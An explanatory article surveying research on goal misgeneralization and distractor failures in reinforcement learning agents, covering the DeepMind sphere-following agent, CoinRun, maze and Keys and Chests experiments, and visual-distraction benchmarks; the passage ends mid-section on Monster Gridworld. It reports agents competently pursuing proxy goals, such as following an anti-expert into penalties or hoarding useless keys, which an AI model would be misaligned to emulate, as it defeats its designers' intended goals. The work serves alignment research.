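# Distractor Failures and Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning Agents

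## What are the two ways an agent can fail in a new environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a number (the reward) that is higher when it does what its designers want, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers can seldom train an agent on every situation it will meet later, and in unfamiliar situations it may fail in two ways. In what researchers call a capability failure, the agent loses its competence and may stand still, run into walls or act erratically. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues something that merely coincided with the reward during training, such as a colour, a place or a companion.

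### One agent that fails in both ways

An agent from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has shown both failures. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues built it to study imitation, and described it first in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) and then in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several large coloured spheres. It has to enter the spheres in a cyclic order, which the program picks at random at the start of each episode (one round of the game) and does not reveal.

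The agent earns a point for entering the correct next sphere and loses a point for entering a wrong one, after which the sequence restarts from that sphere. The first sphere of an episode always earns a point. The agent may go round the ring in either direction, so a random guess at the order of five spheres is correct one time in twelve.

In training, the agent doesn't have to guess the order, because it can watch an expert, a scripted bot that knows the order and walks it. The expert sometimes disappears, so the agent must also remember what it saw. The agent became very good at this. Every game has two equally rewarding solutions, one in each direction, and in 1,000 test trials, every correct round the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. When the experimenters left the expert out of the world entirely, the agent could not solve the task.

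Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then tested the agent in conditions absent from training. In one test they flipped its view vertically, and the agent got stuck. In another they left the view unchanged but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert skilfully and was penalized repeatedly.

When paired with the expert, the trained agent scores about as well as the expert. An agent that idles or acts at random usually ends an episode with 0 or 1, because it touches no spheres or bumps into one by chance. When paired with the anti-expert, the trained agent scored far below that. With five spheres in a ring, a bot that always skips one sphere never makes a correct step, so an agent that follows it into ten spheres finishes with −8. An agent can lose that many points only if it can cross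 the terrain, get past the obstacles and find one sphere after another, and it learned these skills in training.

The agent also observes its reward, so it could in principle have noticed the penalties and stopped following. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw a related failure in their own tests. When the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route alone. They found this unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

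"Follow the partner" is only a rough name for what the agent pursues, since the agent keeps going after the partner is gone. It may have memorised a path across the ground or an order of spheres. The experimenters did not determine which, but they proposed testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the expert partner disappears.

### What a trained agent consists of

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Given the agent's observations, the policy assigns a probability to each action the agent could take next. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed after training. The sphere agent's network includes a memory that carries over from one step to the next, so the agent can still pick up information within an episode. But penalties no longer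 change its weights, so it has to respond to an anti-expert with the policy it already has.

An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at each step. The sphere agent senses its surroundings with simulated LIDAR, using a 14 by 14 grid of rays. Each ray returns the type of the first object it hits, the distance to it and, if the object is a sphere, its colour. Most agents that play video games receive pixels instead, which are harder to interpret because they aren't labelled as part of a coin or part of the scenery. These agents usually process the image with a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture and so responds to the same edge or patch of colour wherever it appears.

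A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, which makes it hard to tell which actions to encourage. Many agents therefore pair the policy, called the actor, with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. In the sphere agent, the actor and critic are outputs of one network and share a memory. After training, only the actor determines what the agent does.

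Training involves many random choices, such as the agent's initial weights and the order of its tasks. The training seed is the number that fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce agents that behave differently, so experimenters repeat their runs with different seeds. Bhoopchand and colleagues averaged their comparisons of training methods over ten seeds.

Much of the research on both failures uses procedurally generated games, in which a program builds each level from random numbers. Procgen is a widely used collection of these games, which are arcade-like and which the agent sees as pixels. An agent that plays thousands of different levels cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses and has to learn skills that carry over. In CoinRun, a Procgen game that appears often in this research, the agent starts at the left of the level, dodges enemies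 and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted CoinRun and other Procgen games for what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Their agents misgeneralized even though they had trained on varied levels, so varied layouts alone do not prevent goal misgeneralization.

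### Several ways of losing competence

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. The new situations are called "off-distribution". The shift can be in what the agent observes, as with the flipped view, or in the transition dynamics, the way the environment responds to the agent's actions.

After a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. One cause is bad perception. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrated capability failure by changing the contrast of a CoinRun agent's observations, while the level, the coin and the rules stayed the same. A distractor is an input that has no bearing on reward, such as contrast, a moving background or a new pattern on the walls. When a distractor corrupts the agent's perception so badly that the agent stops acting competently,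 the result is a perceptual distractor failure. The flipped sphere world also causes a failure of perception, but there the experimenters added nothing irrelevant to the scene. They turned the agent's view upside down, which kept all the information it needed.

An agent can also perceive everything correctly and still fail because the movements it learned no longer work. If someone doubled the gravity in CoinRun, the agent would see the gap ahead, jump where jumping used to work, and fall in.

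An agent's memory can also fail in a new environment. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand's team tested the sphere agent in worlds with rougher terrain and denser obstacles than any in its training. When both were well beyond the training range, the agent still followed the expert almost perfectly but could not continue the route after the expert left. This was a partial loss of competence, affecting one skill among several, and distractors did not cause it. A poor score outside the training distribution is therefore weak evidence of a perceptual problem until someone has checked the other explanations.

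### Why the reward is not to blame

People easily confuse goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, a better-known problem in which designers reward the wrong thing by mistake and the agent exploits the mistake. DeepMind's *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by noting that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the designers' specification is correct.

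The sphere game illustrates the difference. Its designers wanted the agent to visit the spheres in the right order, and they rewarded exactly that, so the agent scored very badly when it followed the anti-expert. If they had instead rewarded staying close to the other character, the same behaviour would have earned full marks, and the reward would have been at fault. The agent's score on the reward as written therefore distinguishes the two failures. The score is high when an agent games its specification, even though the designers didn't want the behaviour, and low when its goal has misgeneralized.

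This failure occurs because two different goals can fit the same training. When the partner is always an expert, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" lead to nearly the same behaviour and earn nearly the same reward. The first is the intended goal, which is the one the reward is based on. The second is a proxy goal, meaning that it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not elsewhere. Training favours a policy that scores well in the situations that occur, and a policy that pursues either goal does so. Following an anti-expert would have earned a heavy penalty, but the agent never trained with one.

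Goal misgeneralization can also happen without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x+y−3. Each example had two unknown values, and the correct procedure was to ask the user for them before calculating. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a needless question first, such as "What's 6?". All ten examples were correct, but none included a case in which asking was unnecessary.

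### Where the distinction comes from

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), drew this distinction in 2018, before it had its present name. He separated "benign" from "malign" failures. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a novel situation. In a malign failure, it continues to behave competently but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano granted that the line is not always clear. For example, a system might predict what a person wants, get the prediction slightly wrong, and then search for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction, so that a small lapse in competence leads it to pursue the wrong goal competently.

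A year later, Mikulik (2019) made the same distinction in *2-D Robustness* and explicitly linked it to Christiano's. The note grew out of work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Mikulik wrote that such a system may break outside its training distribution, or it may competently achieve an objective other than the one its designers trained it on. He considered the competent failure more dangerous in general.

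Mikulik proposed describing robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment, meaning how closely the goal the system pursues still matches the intended one. The usual practice is to treat robustness as a single number, the drop in performance on the intended goal when the system leaves its training distribution. An agent that keeps both its capabilities and its alignment in a new environment does what its designers hoped. An agent that keeps its capabilities but loses its alignment shows goal misgeneralization. An agent can also fail by losing its capabilities, and its alignment is then hard to judge, because an agent stuck in a corner gives little sign of pursuing any goal.

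In CoinRun, reward alone doesn't distinguish an agent that has kept its skills from one that has lost them. The videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization* include an agent trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent dodges the monsters, passes the coin and reaches the end of the level, where the episode eventually times out with a reward of zero. An agent that walked into the first monster would also score zero, so the two are equally unrobust on the usual measure, though the first has kept nearly all its skill and the second has none. The score is more informative in the sphere game because, unlike many games, it deducts points for wrong steps. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal there scores below a random policy.

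The two-axis picture also shows, as a single scale cannot, that more robustness can be worse. If an agent's goal will differ from the intended one in a new environment, making the agent more capable there only makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Mikulik suggested that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused instead.

Mikulik conceded that measurement is the weak point. The drop in score is easy to compute, but in 2019 nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes. One reader proposed using the system's off-distribution behaviour to infer what reward it seemed to be pursuing, then training a new system on that reward and counting the training steps it needed to match the original. If the inferred reward was right, the count would indicate how much capability had survived.

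Another reader asked whether pure capability failures exist at all. A reply under *2-D Robustness* pointed to robots that plan by searching through possible movements. In a new domain, these robots often do poorly on a reward that their programmers wrote by hand. They have the right goal, but the search cannot find a good plan for reaching it. This can happen even when their cameras and sensors work properly.

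The terminology settled later. Two posts from June 2021 called the alignment axis "objective robustness", and an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues used the term "objective robustness failure". In the published version, they adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah's team. Bhoopchand and colleagues called the same failure "objective misgeneralisation" in 2022 and 2023.

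## How do irrelevant inputs break an agent?

An agent that plays from pixels has to choose its actions from a picture of the game's state, without direct access to the state itself, such as the exact distance to the next gap. A new background changes the picture but not the state, the rules or the reward. If the agent then fails, the fault is in how it turns the picture into an action, as it was for the sphere agent when the experimenters flipped its view.

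### From pixels to actions

A convolutional network computes numbers called features from the image, each a weighted sum of the pixels under one filter. Later layers combine these features into more abstract ones, and the last layer converts them into a score for each action. Sky pixels enter the sums in the same way as coin pixels, so a new sky changes the features too. If the later weights cancel this change, the agent acts as before. Otherwise the scores shift, and a different action may score highest.

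Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, put this chain into a formula. KAGE-Bench is a set of tests built on a simple platform game in which experimenters can change one visual property at a time. In a state s, the game draws a picture o with probability O(o | s), which depends on the visual settings. The policy then chooses an action a with probability π(a | o). Summing over all the pictures that the game might draw gives the probability of each action in each state:

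P(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) · O(o | s)

Cherepanov and colleagues call P the induced state policy. They proved that an agent playing from pixels behaves and scores exactly like an agent that sees the true state and follows P. Changing the background therefore has the same effect as replacing the agent's policy with another one in the same game. Nobody trained the new policy, and it may be much worse. The proof covers agents that have no memory and act only on the current picture.

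### Why a constant background leaves a weak spot

Training does not necessarily make an agent insensitive to a background that carries no information. It adjusts weights according to their effect on reward, and it cannot isolate the effect of a pixel that never changes.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a coin either to its left or to its right. It can walk left, walk right or stand still. It observes two numbers: x, which is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and b, the brightness of one background pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Its policy is linear. It computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score:

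- walk right: x
- walk left: −x
- stand still: 0.01 · b

During training the background is always black, so b is 0. When the coin is on the right, the three scores are 1, −1 and 0, and the agent walks right. The agent walks left when the coin is on the left, so it makes no mistakes in training. The weight of 0.01 is left over from the network's random initialization. Gradient-based training changes each weight in this policy in proportion to its input, and b was always 0, so this weight never changed.

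When the background turns white, standing still scores 2.55 in every state, while walking never scores more than 1. The agent therefore stands still wherever the coin is, which is always wrong. Its information about the coin and the weights it applies to that information are as good as before, but the background term outweighs them. The agent switches abruptly from always being right at any brightness below 100 to always being wrong above it.

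Training on a grey background would not have solved the problem. If b had always been 100, the agent could have learned a score of 0.01 · b − 1 for standing still. This score is 0 on the grey background but 1.55 on a white one. Training constrains only the sum of the two terms, so the weight on b can be any size as long as the constant offsets it at b = 100.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) analysed linear policies whose training outcome they could calculate exactly. They showed that gradient descent cannot remove the part of the initial random weights that lies in directions the training observations never cover. A real image has thousands of background pixels, so small leftover weights can add up. In a harder simulated control problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number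 of irrelevant inputs.

Deep networks show signs of the same weakness, even though they are not linear. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) judged which pixels matter by how sensitive an agent's policy was to each one. This method worked poorly on its own when the background never changed. They suspected that the policy was very sensitive to the static background because any change to it would immediately take the agent outside its training data.

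In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues trained some agents against a black background and others against red, green and blue ones, then tested both groups on purple, lime and indigo. The agents trained on black lost 99% of their success rate, and those trained on three colours lost 19%. Agents trained with one photograph as a background and tested with another lost 10%, possibly because a single photograph contains many colours.

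### The Distracting Control Suite

Much of the early evidence came from simulated robots. The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk or a simplified cheetah run, with scores of up to 1,000. In its original scenes, the camera, colours and background never change. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) keeps the physics of six tasks and adds three kinds of distraction. It projects videos onto the background, changes the colours of all the objects, and moves the camera around the scene. Each distraction has an intensity between 0 and 1, and can either stay fixed for an episode or vary smoothly within it.

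They first trained agents without any distraction. The better training methods, which all crop the images at random, averaged between about 800 and 836 points. Stone and colleagues then added one distraction at a time without further training. The best agents lost half their score at these points:

- colour: an intensity of 0.6, which allows each colour channel to shift by up to 60% of its range
- camera: an intensity of 0.2, which lets the camera swing up to 18 degrees in each direction
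- background: a blend containing less than 10% of the video and more than 90% of the original background

The agents were thus far more sensitive to a faint, unfamiliar video than to large changes in colour. Motion made no apparent difference, since an agent that had never seen the distraction did about as badly with a still frame as with a playing video.

Training with the distractions present repaired some of this damage. It helped most with backgrounds, somewhat with camera positions and hardly at all with colours. As Stone and colleagues added more background videos to the training set, scores on those videos fell, while scores on unseen videos rose and then levelled off.

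Agents did much worse when the distractions were combined. In the "easy" benchmark, with low intensities and four videos, one of the best methods fell from 820 points to 343 when the distractions moved. At "medium" intensity, with eight videos, it scored 103. Agents in the medium setting barely outperformed a blind baseline, for which the experimenters turned the camera away from the scene. The combined loss was also larger than the separate effects would predict. In the easy setting, the same method kept 80% of its score with the camera changes alone, 97% with the colour changes and 87% with the backgrounds. Multiplying these gives 68%, but with all three together it kept only 42%.

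These combined scores reflect more than distribution shift, because the agents were also trained with the distractions and many never became competent as a result. The tests on agents trained without distractions are better evidence of how distractions affect a skill that an agent already has.

### How current visual agents fare

Later agents learn from fewer trials and often use better image processing, but many still break when the scenery changes. For KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard convolutional agent with ten seeds on each of 34 pairs of visual settings, where the two settings in a pair differ in one property. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers nearly the full course in time.

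| What changes | Success rate in training setting | Success rate after the change | Loss in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |
| Added objects or characters | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 31% |
| Colour of the level | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Lighting | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Image filters, such as contrast or hue | 83% | 11% | 12% |

The figures use the best result each run reached during training, so an agent may do worse at the end of training. The results behind the averages also vary widely. Adding walking skeletons barely lowered the agent's success rate, but adding seven shapes that looked exactly like the agent cut it by 92%. These shapes are irrelevant to the reward, but they make it hard to tell which shape the agent controls.

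Robot arms show a similar pattern. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to lift a cube, open a door, fit a nut and, with a second arm, put a peg in a hole, then changed textures, colours and brightness. Five earlier methods, three of them designed to cope with unfamiliar visuals, kept between 67% and 89% of their training score under easy changes but only 24% to 34% under hard ones. Lifting was the most fragile task. An agent trained with the popular method DrQ-v2 scored 242 on it in training, 17 under easy changes and less than 1 under medium or hard changes.

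Pham and colleagues' own agent kept 80% of its score under hard changes. It uses a depth camera, whose readings don't depend on colour, to decide which parts of the colour image to blank out. The tasks and the robot were the same, so its success supports the view that irrelevant pixels caused much of the damage.

In the most recent comparison, *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images only and tested them under seven types of distraction, using ten training seeds. Three widely used agents, DrQ-v2, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, averaged about 600 to 635 points on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and between 40 and 64 on four robot-arm tasks. A few good results account for much of the low robot-arm averages. The middle half of TD-MPC2's results on those tasks averaged 1.7. Park and colleagues' new method averaged 778 on the Control Suite tasks and 132 on the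 robot-arm tasks, but unseen camera rotations remained difficult for it.

### When a world model learns the scenery

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 both contain a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. The agent compresses each picture into a short code and predicts how the code will change if it takes a given action. It can then try out actions in the simulator, so it needs much less practice in the real environment.

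Distractors can harm such an agent in the way already described, and the simulator may amplify the harm. A strange background produces a code unlike any from training. The model predicts the next code from this one, then predicts another from its own prediction, so an initial error can grow at every step. Park and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of their method. On two robot tasks, the agent kept 88% of its score without the part that steadies the code, but only 46% without the part that steadies the predictions. This suggests that prediction errors cause much of the harm. Still, agents with world models are not always more fragile. TD-MPC2 scored slightly below DrQ-v2, which has no world model, but DreamerV3 scored above it on both sets of tasks, possibly because TD-MPC2 plans through its predictions whenever it acts, while DreamerV3 uses them mainly to train its policy.

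A world model can also go wrong during training, even if the scene never changes afterwards. Dreamer agents train the model partly by making it reconstruct each picture from the code, and every pixel counts towards the error. The animal the agent controls may fill only a small part of the picture, so if the background is intricate but predictable, the model can reduce its error more by learning the background than by learning how the animal moves. A network of limited size may then have little capacity left for the animal.

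Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found early evidence for this in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*. They trained an earlier Dreamer agent on the cheetah task with world models of half, normal and double size. With a simple background, model size hardly mattered, so even the smallest model could represent the cheetah. With a complex background, scores were much lower but rose with each increase in size. The cheetah was no harder to model, so the background must have been using up capacity. In another task, the agent had to push a blue block to a goal among similar-looking objects, and its reconstructions confused the blue block with a yellow distractor.

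Hutson and colleagues designed a harsher test. They put a grid of coloured squares behind the cheetah and chose the grid's pattern from 2,500 possibilities, using only the time elapsed and the agent's previous action. The pattern is useless for controlling the cheetah, but a model can learn to predict it completely, and DreamerV3 did. Its reconstructions reproduced the background accurately, while the cheetah became blurred or disappeared into the squares. The agent's average score fell from 521 on the ordinary cheetah task to 158 with the grid. On a task where a one-legged hopper has to stand up, it fell from 867 to 5.

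DrQ-v2's score fell less on the cheetah task, from 736 to 565. Its image network learns together with its critic, so it has no separate objective of reproducing the scenery. On the hopper task its score fell from 753 to 210, with large differences between its three training runs. The comparison therefore supports the capacity explanation more clearly for the cheetah than for the hopper. In both tasks the patterned background was present from the start of training, so DreamerV3 failed to learn the skill in the first place.

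### What a distractor failure looks like

Scores usually fall as a distraction grows stronger, even if the task stays the same. Stone and colleagues saw this in every method they tested. In KAGE-Bench, success fell progressively as the experimenters added objects that looked like the agent, up to eleven in total. A single decision can still flip suddenly, as in the corridor example, but different decisions flip at different levels of distraction, so the average score tends to decline gradually.

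The agent's actions also stop fitting the situation. If the background pushes one action's score above all the others, the agent gets stuck repeating that action. If a moving background makes the scores fluctuate, the agent may behave erratically. Its behaviour doesn't serve another goal well in either case. The corridor agent just stands still, which takes no skill and doesn't suggest that it is pursuing anything.

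Real failures are often less complete. With unfamiliar image filters, the KAGE-Bench agent still covered 88% of its usual distance, although its success rate fell from 83% to 11%. Its movement to the right is weak evidence that it was competently pursuing "go right" instead of finishing the course, because a policy that simply holds down the right and jump buttons finishes this game 59% of the time, though it incurs heavy penalties for jumping. Moving right would be better evidence of competence in a game where the agent has to see and avoid obstacles along the way.

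### When irrelevant pixels predict progress

Unlike the backgrounds discussed so far, some irrelevant parts of an image do help an agent during training. Song and colleagues call the resulting failure observational overfitting. They trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with rewards for moving right, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence an agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects.

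These details have no effect on the game, but they correlate with progress through a level. Sonic's training levels unfold predictably, so an agent that has practised a level can use the clock to work out roughly where it is and when to jump. The background scrolls backwards as Sonic moves forwards, so it also indicates progress. Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a training reward of 5,000, the point at which they stopped training the agents that saw the whole screen.

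On an unseen level, the clock still runs but no longer indicates which obstacle comes next. When the experimenters covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains of roughly 10% exceed the usual variation between runs, but test scores remained far below training scores. The scoreboard contributed to the poor performance on new levels, but probably only slightly.

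Song and colleagues' linear analysis shows how an agent can come to depend on irrelevant inputs even when it has perfect information. In the simplest version, the agent has to cancel a random displacement with a single action. It sees the displacement through a signal that works the same way in every level and through scenery that encodes it differently in each level. In any one training level, the agent can use either source or any mixture of the two. If training starts from zero weights, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights, which uses both. By their formula, after training on m levels with unrelated scenery, a share m/(m + 1) of the correct action comes from the signal, which is half for one level and nine tenths for nine. In a new level, the scenery's contribution becomes noise, so an agent trained on one level makes, on average, only half the correction it needs.

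A network's design affects how easily it learns from scenery. In another control task, Song and colleagues showed three convolutional networks only the scenery. The simplest network could memorize 30 levels, a more elaborate one could memorize two, and the largest could not memorize even two. In CoinRun, the largest of these networks generalizes best to new levels and the simplest generalizes worst. A policy network with more capacity therefore doesn't necessarily rely more on irrelevant details.

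Observational overfitting and goal misgeneralization both result from a correlation in training that later stops holding, but they differ in how the agent uses that correlation. The Sonic agent uses the clock as a cue to its position, and nothing suggests that it is trying to reach a particular time. When the clock no longer matches its position, the agent may jump at the wrong moment. An agent with a misgeneralized goal can time its jumps correctly and still head for the wrong place.

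## How does an agent come to pursue the wrong goal?

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training, with that correlation weakening or disappearing in the new environment.

### Why both conditions are necessary

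Training on varied levels keeps an agent from memorising its moves. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) measured how much variety CoinRun requires. Agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only 62% to 64% of unseen ones. Completion of unseen levels rose to about 90% with 3,000 training levels and more than 99% with 100,000. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of each level, much as the Sonic agent relied on the clock. Such an agent will often fail in a new level whatever its goal is.

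If an agent succeeds in training while pursuing the wrong goal, that goal must be a proxy that brought in reward there. But the match between proxy and reward doesn't have to be perfect, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal there and score badly on the intended one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most one point in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never reaches the optimum exactly, and training that stops within 0.02 of the best score may produce this agent.

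Their theorem generalises the example. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but still pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards. The loss can be large if distinguishing levels are common in the new environment.

The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the coin scores just as well in training as one that runs to the end of the level, so the two conditions are not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also consider the conditions easy to satisfy, since almost every real-world problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. In their view, the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training method to reach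 one solution rather than others that fit the training equally well.

### CoinRun: the coin at the right-hand end

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when they happened to run into it. Agents trained with different seeds behaved the same way.

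The agents were still good at getting past enemies and obstacles, and the proxy goal "move right" or "get to the end of the level" explains their behaviour.

The share of coins collected can misleadingly suggest partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59% of them, only slightly more than the 55.5% achieved by a crude program that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent left the coin in plain view behind it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

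jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same experiments, suggested that training favours moving right over reaching the coin because moving right is simpler in terms of actions. The design of the game makes this plausible. The picture is centred on the agent and shows only part of the level, so the agent has to move right for much of a training level without seeing the coin. An agent that has learned to do this reaches the coin if it keeps moving right, so it makes few mistakes that paying attention to the coin would correct.

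### The cheese in the corner

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese. The mazes varied throughout training, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. It could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, and a proxy goal of reaching that corner explains its behaviour.

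The idea that agents prefer simple actions fits this result less well. A path through a maze turns in many directions, so the agent cannot reach the corner by repeating one movement. The user adamShimi commented on the forum post that navigating to the corner seems significantly more complex than always moving right. The corner may still be easier to learn than the cheese because it is the same destination in every maze, but the experiment did not test this.

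The agent also relied on location when location was an unreliable guide. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the upper right corner, and enlarged the region from run to run. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

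Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar when they rebuilt the game in a simpler form and moved the cheese away from the corner in a few training levels. With standard training, the agent continued to misgeneralize until about 10% of the levels were of this kind. On these levels it scored badly at reaching the cheese but well at reaching the corner, so it could still navigate. These results agree with the theorem in that a proxy can survive some contrary evidence, and they show that the amount needed to correct it can be substantial.

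### Why an agent may learn the proxy first

Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to be easier to learn than the intended goal when the proxy depends on simpler features or is denser. A goal is dense if the agent often achieves part of it. An untrained agent acts almost at random and can learn only from what it stumbles upon, so it gets more practice at a dense goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for reproductive fitness but has produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. People eat much more often than they have children, and in the past, those who sought food also tended to leave more descendants.

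A proxy can even be better to learn than the true goal for an agent with limited experience or computing power. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Satinder Singh and others, who noted that such agents often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy reward. This makes it less surprising that agents learn proxies, since following one may be the quickest way to a good score.

An agent's own lack of skill can also make a proxy look correct. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, describes a grid on which an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down. The grid starts with ten trees, and new ones grow faster when more are standing. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 22% with five trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

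Early in training, the agent chopped trees so slowly that the grid stayed almost full, so any improvement in its chopping raised its reward. Its experience up to then fit the goal "chop trees as fast as possible" as well as the intended goal of chopping sustainably. As the agent improved, it chopped down every tree in most of its grids and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It kept training and eventually learned to spare the last trees. An agent whose weights were frozen at its first peak of reward could not have learned this.

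Once an agent has learned a proxy, the proxy may hinder it from learning other goals. The best evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them further with a different target object. To test the agents, they put two objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first. Agents still preferred features of the first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked those features.

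When the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they developed a much weaker preference for the second target's other feature than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. Brown and Young relate this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that a network already relies on suppresses the learning of others. In CoinRun, a habit of moving right could suppress learning about the coin in the same way. But these agents learned about objects in separate stages, so the evidence for what happens within a single CoinRun training run is indirect.

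### Keys that open nothing

In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up every key it touches, and reaching a chest with a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It could still find its way, pick up keys and open chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In his comments on the forum post, adamShimi described it slightly differently, as "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour until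 the keys run out.

In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training didn't discourage this because every key was useful. Their training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so an agent needs all three keys to open as many chests as possible. Chests are plentiful, so the hard part is finding keys. Picking up a key also happens more often than the reward, because it always comes first. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so seven of the keys are worthless.

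Collecting useless keys takes time, and in the original experiment a reward lost 0.1% of its value for every step of delay. If each of seven surplus keys required a detour of 20 steps, any chest opened afterwards would lose about 13% of its value. This penalty is mild compared with that for missing the coin in CoinRun, which leaves the agent with no reward.

The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures while chests remained unopened. It seems to have also made a perceptual mistake, treating a picture of a key in the inventory as a key in the maze. This mistake supports the claim that the agent was pursuing keys as a proxy, because an agent looking only for chests would have had no reason to go there.

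### Shields after the monsters are gone

Goal misgeneralization can also be partial. *Goal Misgeneralization* shows this with a game called Monster Gridworld, played on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects but nothing for shields. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses a point each time it collides with one, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

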